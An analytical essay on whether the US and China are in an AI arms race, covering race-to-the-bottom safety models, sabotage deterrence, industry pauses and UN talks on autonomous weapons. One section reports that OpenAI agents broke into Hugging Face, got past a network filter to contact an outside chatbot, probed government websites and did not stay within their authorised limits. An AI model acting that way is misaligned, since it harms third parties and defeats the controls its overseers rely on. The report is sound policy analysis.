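American officials often talk as if a race were under way. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

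The US government's conduct fits the slogan of an AI arms race less well. It has allowed Nvidia to ship highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in an arms race would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up. In early 2025 it also tried to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who according to Rendall and colleagues included most of its AI staff.

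Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that the two countries are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, citing AI's share of the US defence budget, which he put at roughly 1 per cent. Like Ding and Mitre, he thinks using a technology well matters more than having it first.

One per cent of a budget of $850 billion, roughly what the Pentagon had in 2025, is still $8.5 billion. Scharre's figure also leaves out most of the relevant spending, because private companies pay for the models that armed forces later adapt. And even low spending could be part of a race if it is rising quickly in response to a rival. A proper test would compare several years of American and Chinese figures, but China publishes too little detail about its defence budget for outsiders to do this. Scharre's figure is good evidence that AI does not yet dominate American military planning, but weaker evidence about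 where that planning is heading.

The race in speed that Scharre fears would not show up in a budget either, because an army could feel forced to automate without spending much more than before.

The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin. Rendall and colleagues find no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and say that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative of a race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from subsidies and light regulation if the government believes there is a race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reports similar findings from studies of Chinese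 official thinking. Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

Public behaviour is an imperfect guide to secret programmes, which can be as large as the Soviet biological weapons programme was. But states can also overestimate a threat. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, so the United States had been responding partly to missiles that did not exist.

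On this evidence, American companies are in a fierce commercial race, and the United States and China are competing to adopt AI and, to some extent, arming with it. There is less evidence of an arms race in the strict sense. The fourth premise is therefore more useful as a warning than as a description of the present. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China may start racing because Americans keep saying that it already is.

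### How fear turns into arming

A state can start an arms race without wanting one. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the mechanism, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, assumes the worst and arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Each may come to think it should strike before the other gets stronger.

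Rendall and colleagues point out that because rivals can only guess at each other's AI capabilities, two governments could go to war, each believing it would probably win. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, draws the unusual conclusion from this that AGI should be developed faster and more openly. She wants to shorten the long period when everyone expects AGI and nobody knows who is close to it, which is the worst time if uncertainty causes the danger. Governments could publish test results without revealing their models, and outsiders could track computing power and electricity use. Once AGI existed, she thinks, rival governments could use it to simulate crises and would be less likely to misread one another.

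Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Faster development would still leave time for precautions if these capabilities are decades away, but it might not if they are two years away.

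Kreps makes a much stronger case for openness than for speed. She admits that a state revealing its progress could lose out to one that does not, so a race tends to produce the secrecy she wants to avoid. Governments could also publish test results and how much computing they use without speeding up development.

### A model of cutting corners

The security dilemma explains why states build more, but it does not explain why they might build carelessly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race can reduce safety even when every team would prefer to avoid a disaster.

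Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

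When all capabilities are public, the result depends on the leader's lead over the second team, d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its chance of a successful project, and so its expected payoff, would then be about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The two options are equally good when

s − d = s × (1 − e), or s = d ÷ e.

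If the leader took any more precautions than this, the second team would gain by gambling. The leader's safety is therefore d ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus this value. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent for a lead of 0.2 and 50 per cent for a lead of 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.5, those chances fall to 60 per cent and zero.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much development time complete safety would require, or whether any amount of time and money could achieve it. The model measures a lead as a fraction of that time, so at maximum enmity a team with a lead of 0.2 can take one-fifth of full precautions and still draw level with a rival that takes none.

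Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know less about one another. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
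| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

As one would expect, more rivals and more hostility make the outcome worse in every column. Surprisingly, the outcome is safest when teams don't know their own strength or how close their competitors are, because a team that knows it is weak or has a close competitor has an added reason to gamble.

This seems to contradict Kreps, who wants rivals to see one another's progress. But she is concerned with governments going to war by mistake, and the model doesn't include war. Openness about capabilities might make war less likely and accidents more likely. In the model, teams also can't see one another's precautions and promise to match them. That kind of openness could make both war and accidents less likely, and Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race to the bottom.

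The model's most doubtful assumption is that every precaution slows development. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objects that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. That is surely true of failures like a customer-service program insulting customers, but it's less clear for rare and catastrophic failures, which might not appear until long after a product had succeeded. The model also has a single finishing line and teams that know their own odds. Overconfident teams would take even more risk than it predicts, while teams that expected many smaller prizes would have less reason to gamble everything on one. The general lesson, that close and bitter races are bad for safety, does not depend on the exact figures.

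### Reasons for racing that count against it

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by those who want the United States to race. The first is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states know this and act to survive. They then ask what rival states would do.

A rival that believed all this would have strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that danger, and none helps the case for racing. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing either. The United States might hide the project, but the electricity, chips and staff would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.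 Better security could stop China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

If the same assumptions hold, the developer is also more likely to lose control of its AI. The sudden leap in capability that a decisive advantage requires would leave engineers very little time to develop new ways of controlling the AI. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a machine that could overpower foreign armies. Even if the developer kept control, a race meant to defend democracy might end democracy at home, through the kind of coup that Amadori and colleagues describe.

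Rendall and colleagues name three risks for a state that joins the race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that rivals would attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see strong evidence of it, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear power over what looks like software research. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

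Their third risk gives both governments a selfish reason to cooperate, because neither would benefit if the other lost control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest sharing methods of controlling AI. Some of those methods might also make a rival's AI more useful, so a government that feared falling behind might keep them to itself.

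#### How much trust restraint requires

People who think an AI arms race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma instead. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (10 rather than 2), and to race if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0).

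With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. But if winning alone were worth 9, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. If winning alone were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore about how good it would be to win. According to RAND, a study by its researchers found that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over AGI.

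Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could reasonably choose to race. American officials might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, so verification would not have to be perfect.

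Katzke and Futerman think such verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be closely tied to both. Katzke and Futerman may be right about a single enormous government project, but so far the leading models have come from companies that sell them to the public.

Their whole argument is also aimed at people who hold the extreme assumptions. They acknowledge that a government can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual military gains can reject the case for a Manhattan Project and still want to stay ahead of China.

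### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. In his view, a country needs a healthy lead over its rivals so that it can give up part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. He also expects a lead to give the United States the strength to secure the international safety rules he wants.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this, since a leader's safety rises with its lead, but speeding up helps only if it widens the gap between the teams. If the United States speeds up and China matches it, the gap stays the same and both finish sooner. If the American effort also makes China more hostile, safety falls even though the gap hasn't changed. Restricting chip sales might widen the gap without speeding up American work, though it could also increase hostility.

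Rendall and colleagues make a more practical objection. Aschenbrenner assumes that an American government with a lead would use it to improve safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares about safety. He also assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse the safety regime afterwards.

A defender of racing can reply that if careful developers stop, careless ones will reach superintelligence first. This is a strong argument against stopping alone when rivals are close behind and unlikely to stop too. It is much weaker if nobody else is trying to reach superintelligence, so it matters a great deal whether China is, and the evidence on that is uncertain.

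Slowing down would also postpone benefits. Brundage, who fears unbridled competition, accepts that competition in AI has many benefits. If AI could speed up the search for new medicines, then during a delay of several years people would die whom those medicines could have saved, though they would be harder to identify than the victims of an accident. This is a reason to slow down only the riskiest work, and to state in advance the conditions for resuming it.

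### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals will not trust one another to hold back, they might threaten one another instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation where either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, no state would bid for sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil a training run, attack data centres through their networks or, as a last resort, bomb them.

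RAND's Mazarr and his colleagues doubt the threat is believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It would also be hard to know when to act, because AI improves in many small steps and no obvious line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. A state that thought it could finish before the attack came would have a reason to hurry.

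A hypothetical example shows how easily such a policy could go wrong. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid in a given year. An intelligence agency detects a bid 90 per cent of the time but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. About 84 per cent of its alarms would then be false, and a government that attacked on every alarm would usually start a conflict with a rival that was not making a bid.

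Covert sabotage would be less dangerous than bombing, but because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, the victim might not realise it had been attacked, or might blame the wrong country. Karl Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that threats of retaliation also work badly when nobody can identify the attacker. Data centres serve hospitals and businesses as well as AI developers, so even a successful attack could harm many people who had nothing to do with the project.

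Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM requires both sides to remain ready to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction was stable during the Cold War because neither side could gain by doing so.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. MAIM is meant to make that impulse more predictable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly restates the original argument as a forecast that great powers would fear for their survival and use force. The point about motives is fair, but a forecast that states will be tempted to attack one another does not show that they should build a policy on it. Clear warnings and agreed limits might make the temptation less dangerous, and they would be worth having even for a government that never intended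 to attack.

### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

Some of MAIM's critics want states to make themselves hard to defeat, so that a rival's progress is less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take this approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND. They propose that the United States protect its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They reject the aim of winning the race and do not try to limit the pace of progress. Their model is the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as each side grew surer it could survive a first strike and retaliate.

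Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is similar but includes a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and strengthen the whole of society against AI-related attacks and accidents.

This approach has a practical advantage over both racing and sabotage because most of it, such as better protection for power stations and hospitals, would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Jackson adds that resilience could bring a competitive advantage. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI at once and gains 100 a year from it, but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only 15. The second country's total net benefit overtakes the first's before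 the end of the seventh year.

The two parts of Mazarr's plan conflict, however. He suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them from attack, while offering the other side transparency and reassurance. Inspectors could not check a data centre hidden from an enemy, and a rival may well assume the worst about it.

Resilience also depends on a country being able to survive a rival's lead in AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one state complete superiority. If that is right, adapting to the transition looks much wiser than threatening war over it. If an AI could instead leap ahead in weeks, a country might not have time to adapt. Stronger defences against foreign attack also would not prevent a developer from losing control of its own AI.

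### What companies did in 2026

The evidence about competition and safety is better for companies than for governments. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did. He also found that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Greater experience with testing may explain some of the change, but he thinks tighter competition does too.

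In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The policy is understandable, since a company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making the world safer. But if every company adopted it, none would pause in a close race, which is when the model's risk is highest.

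OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that the company had suspended some of the later training of its newest models for two weeks, and OpenAI said it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the wider pause to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

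So a leading company can pause, even in a fierce commercial race. But each pause followed a failure that OpenAI had seen in its own systems, and an AI agent that ignores its limits is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A company has much less reason to pause for a danger that has not yet appeared. The pauses were also short enough that by December OpenAI had a public version of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

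Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. Two years earlier, in an essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, he had wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". His new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

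Outside evaluators could discourage companies from cutting corners by telling the public when they do. Companies would still fear that a competitor will get ahead, which is why they cut corners in the first place. Coordinating the pace of development would address that fear directly, but companies cannot easily do this by themselves. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and any company outside such an agreement would gain from the others' restraint.

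Employees of AI companies have therefore asked governments in an open letter to pace AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* assesses the letter and finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less certain how far this automation would speed up AI development or create severe risks. It recommends preparing now and slowing down only if necessary. The government would first specify the point at which automated research was likely to become severely dangerous, then change companies' incentives once they passed that point.

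A threshold of this kind would delay fewer benefits than a general pause, and every company would know the rule in advance. But it would be difficult to set, because the most important evidence would come from the companies' own laboratories. An American threshold would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so none of them would fall behind the others by obeying it, though it would not cover developers in China.

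## Agreements between states on military AI

A government can make rules for its own companies and army, but it can limit a foreign army only by force or by agreement. States have tried to limit many earlier weapons by agreement. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare those attempts and conclude that a limit has to be both desirable and feasible.

A government decides whether a limit on a weapon is desirable by weighing the weapon's military value against its "horribleness", by which Lamberth and Scharre mean cruel wounds, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting the political or military order. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but states have mostly stopped using gas and have kept nuclear weapons, because no other weapon can replace them. Governments also want any limit to bind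 their enemies. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same.

A limit on a weapon is feasible if the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, if armies can keep to it in combat, if each side can see whether the other is complying, and if only a few states have to join. Simple bans tend to survive a war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union could be complicated because only two states had to agree on them and because they limited what each side built in peacetime, not how it fought.

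### A ban that held and two that failed

In 1995 states banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban sets no limit on a laser's power, so engineers could not make the ban obsolete by building a new type of laser. Nobody inspects laser factories, but army doctors would probably notice a breach because they would treat the blinded soldiers. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success so far.

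The ban on blinding lasers took little away from armies. In their earlier report for CNAS, Scharre and Lamberth point out that armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy temporarily, with much the same effect on the battlefield. They also admit that it is not obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. The ban is therefore good evidence that states can agree to give up a weapon they hardly need, but not that they would give up one they value.

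The history of submarine warfare shows what can happen when a rule gets in the way of fighting. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and see to the crew's safety before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable to even a lightly armed merchant ship. States restated the rule in 1930 and 1936, and Germany accepted it. In the Second World War Germany soon abandoned it again, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule failed even though everyone could see the breaches, because it took away the submarine's main advantage, which was hiding.

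A rule that a person must approve every attack could fail in the same way, because an army that followed it would lose more drones to jamming than an enemy that ignored it. The comparison is weaker away from the front line, where radio links are more reliable and a delay of a few minutes matters less.

Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities at the start of the Second World War. That restraint broke down after German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rule is harder to maintain if an army can break it by accident. This is a problem for rules on autonomous weapons, which may strike targets that nobody chose, and whose victims may not believe that the strike was a mistake.

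### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty of 1980. Members add protocols to the treaty, each on one kind of weapon. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and others cover mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. A protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The convention has 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time. In practice, governments follow one another's lead and few like to block a text alone, so a harmless proposal has a better chance than this, but one that a great power opposes has a far lower chance.

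Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Members added a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Consensus also has an advantage, because the states that build most of the world's advanced weapons take part in the talks and any protocol would have their consent. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban is hard to call successful if most states ratify it but the states that make or use the weapon do not.

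#### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, they failed to agree on a limit and sent the subject back to a group of government experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

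Most proposals have two tiers, a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the others. Governments and campaigners disagree about which weapons to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The German foreign ministry speaks of banning fully autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control.

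The German version of the ban would change little, because hardly any commander wants a weapon that nobody can control. States would give up little by accepting it, as with the ban on blinding lasers. The Red Cross version would take away weapons that armies may well want, such as a drone that hunts infantry without a radio link, which would have great military value in a war like the one in Ukraine. "Targets people" is also a much clearer criterion than "unpredictable", since every weapon is unpredictable to some degree.

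The experts' text also had gaps. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost from the German news site heise, noted that it lacked provisions on whether weapons must be traceable, predictable or reliable, and did not cover AI that selects targets for people to approve, such as Israel's systems in Gaza. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reported that the American and Russian delegations in Geneva had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

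Even if the clause had survived, it might not have changed much in Gaza, where both the army and its critics say a person approved each target. A useful rule would have to specify what a check involves, such as how long it lasts and what evidence the reviewer sees.

### What the November conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that members negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had also asked for a one-year mandate.

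The conference instead told members "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. Anews reported that a group of governmental experts will do the work and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said members would decide at the end whether to make the text binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

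Some reports described this outcome as a collapse and others as the start of formal negotiations. Members have moved from listing the elements of an instrument, as they did under the previous mandate, to writing the instrument itself, with a deadline in 2028. But the new mandate does not settle which weapons the text will ban or whether it will be legally binding, and any member can still block the result.

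#### Who opposed a binding mandate

Russia did the most to prevent an agreement. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had stalled deliberately from the first day. Its procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, and the conference never carried out its regular review of how members apply the existing protocols. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. The United States asked for five years instead of two, but the same diplomats said its delegation, unlike Russia's, had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

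Accounts of the other military powers' positions conflict. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's report at length, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of a binding law. It also reports that China, Iran, and European and NATO states, including Ukraine, supported a new protocol or were ready to accept one. The German foreign ministry told heise that it would negotiate a binding protocol that everyone could accept, but that it could also support something else. Germany therefore seems to have been willing to accept either a binding protocol or another kind of agreement, so a reporter could fairly describe its position as support or as reluctance.

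China's readiness may also mean less than it appears to. In earlier talks, it defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few if any real weapons would qualify. One of its criteria was that nobody could switch the weapon off once it was active.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. She said the way to a treaty "is still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can agree a whole treaty in 15 months, and rejected the American proposal to spend five years on the mandate.

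#### Whether it matters that rules are binding

The conference focused mainly on whether the rules would be legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre think legal status has had little effect on whether limits succeed. Germany used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty against some forms of it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts exports of certain missiles, has had some success although it is not legally binding. They think states hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind.

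That is persuasive about armies fighting for survival but less so about peacetime, when lawyers and procurement officials have more influence. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted on using AI for "every lawful purpose". If the United States had ratified a treaty against some autonomous weapons, using Claude to build or operate them would not have been a lawful purpose, and the company would not have needed its own clause. Lamberth and Scharre themselves mention Morrow's finding that democracies' domestic institutions make them somewhat more likely to keep a treaty after an enemy has broken it. A binding rule could therefore restrain democracies more than dictatorships, which helps explain why a democracy might hesitate to sign one.

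#### How anyone would notice a breach

A breach of a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to detect because it would be in the software. This is one reason such weapons fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. The CNAS report describes software inspections as a weak remedy, since the owner could change the program afterwards, and examines several alternatives.

One option is to limit something visible. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they ran. Cold War treaties took this approach when they banned whole classes of missile, although both sides were worried about the nuclear warheads. Intelligence services could find a drone factory or see the drones in use. But small armed drones steered by people are now among the main weapons in Ukraine, and neither Russia nor Ukraine would give them up.

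States may reject a limit they can verify because it would take away too many useful weapons, and they may be unable to verify a limit they would accept. This problem is a bigger obstacle than Russia's tactics, because it would remain even if Russia changed its position.

### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the convention

In October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Red Cross described as a call to negotiate an instrument. A similar resolution had won 156 votes in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Such resolutions are not legally binding, so a state gives up very little by voting for one.

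Fewer states have gone as far as saying they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. More than 70 had done so by August 2026, up from 42 in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members of the convention among them, just over half of its membership, but a majority is not enough under a consensus rule.

Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines. When the convention's members agreed only on weak restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to draft a ban, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that some observers and former military officials now want governments to prepare for a similar process on autonomous weapons.

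Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but its supporters hoped to make mines so disreputable that outsiders would also stop using them. This partly worked for a time, and most of the trade in anti-personnel mines disappeared. However, Russia used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty. Lamberth and Scharre counted the landmine ban among the successes in 2023, before these withdrawals, which fit their view that restraint depends on reciprocity.

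Landmines were also easier to campaign against than autonomous weapons. States can count and destroy mines, and the victims are visible decades later. Nobody could tell from an injury whether software or a soldier had chosen the target. A treaty among willing states might still be worth having, because its members would have to agree on what counts as human control and write that into their contracts with arms makers. Many of those makers sell to several countries and might prefer to build to one standard. But members with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty would face the same pressure to leave that Finland and Poland faced over the landmine treaty.

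### Pledges without legal force

Where governments will not accept a treaty, they sometimes make political pledges, which take effect at once and need no ratification.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who accepted it | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Probably only through spies or a defector |
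| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training, and a way to switch systems off | More than 50 states, led by the United States, without China or Russia | Through leaks, or an inquiry after an accident |
| A Coruña summit declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and risk assessment | 35 of the 85 countries attending, without the United States or China | In the same ways |
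| US-China dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents | The United States and China | One side would stop answering |

#### Nuclear command

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, which also covered actions critical to informing that decision.

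That difference matters because a president who personally orders a launch has kept the Biden-Xi pledge, even if software detected the supposed attack, estimated its size and drew up the list of responses. If the software is wrong, the president may have only minutes to discover it. The wider pledge would in principle cover this kind of automation, but governments have wide latitude to decide what counts as "critical".

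CNAS points out that an adversary probably could not see whether a state was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command. Governments guard these systems more closely than almost anything else, since an inspector who learned how orders travel would also learn how to interrupt them. A launch would not reveal a breach either, because a missile looks the same whether a person or an AI ordered it.

The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons has some force because few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. They would be tempted to automate launches mainly because they fear that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. In the Cold War this fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders if its commanders were dead, though a small crew in a bunker reportedly still made the final decision. If AI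 makes governments more afraid of a disarming attack, they will be more tempted to break the pledge, and outsiders will not be able to tell whether they have. Measures that help leaders and their communications survive an attack would therefore protect human control better than repeating the pledge.

#### Declarations on responsible use

The American declaration of 2023 is mostly a list of good engineering and management practices, such as having senior officials oversee the most consequential systems and ensuring that operators understand what their equipment can and cannot do. An early version promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

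The declaration adds little to testing against failure in combat, since armies already want weapons that work. It adds more on legal reviews and checks for bias, which mainly protect people on the other side. It may also help smaller armies that buy AI from abroad and have few specialists, since it gives them a list of things to demand from the seller. It cannot restrain Russia or China, which have not endorsed it.

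Support for the summits on responsible military AI has shrunk. The United States and China were both among the roughly 60 governments that endorsed a modest call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the one from the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine did sign in 2026. They are serious military powers, but their signatures give the United States and China no assurance about each other.

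#### The United States and China

Some useful agreements need only the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. In November, American delegates in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries, but the delegates still declined to support a binding treaty.

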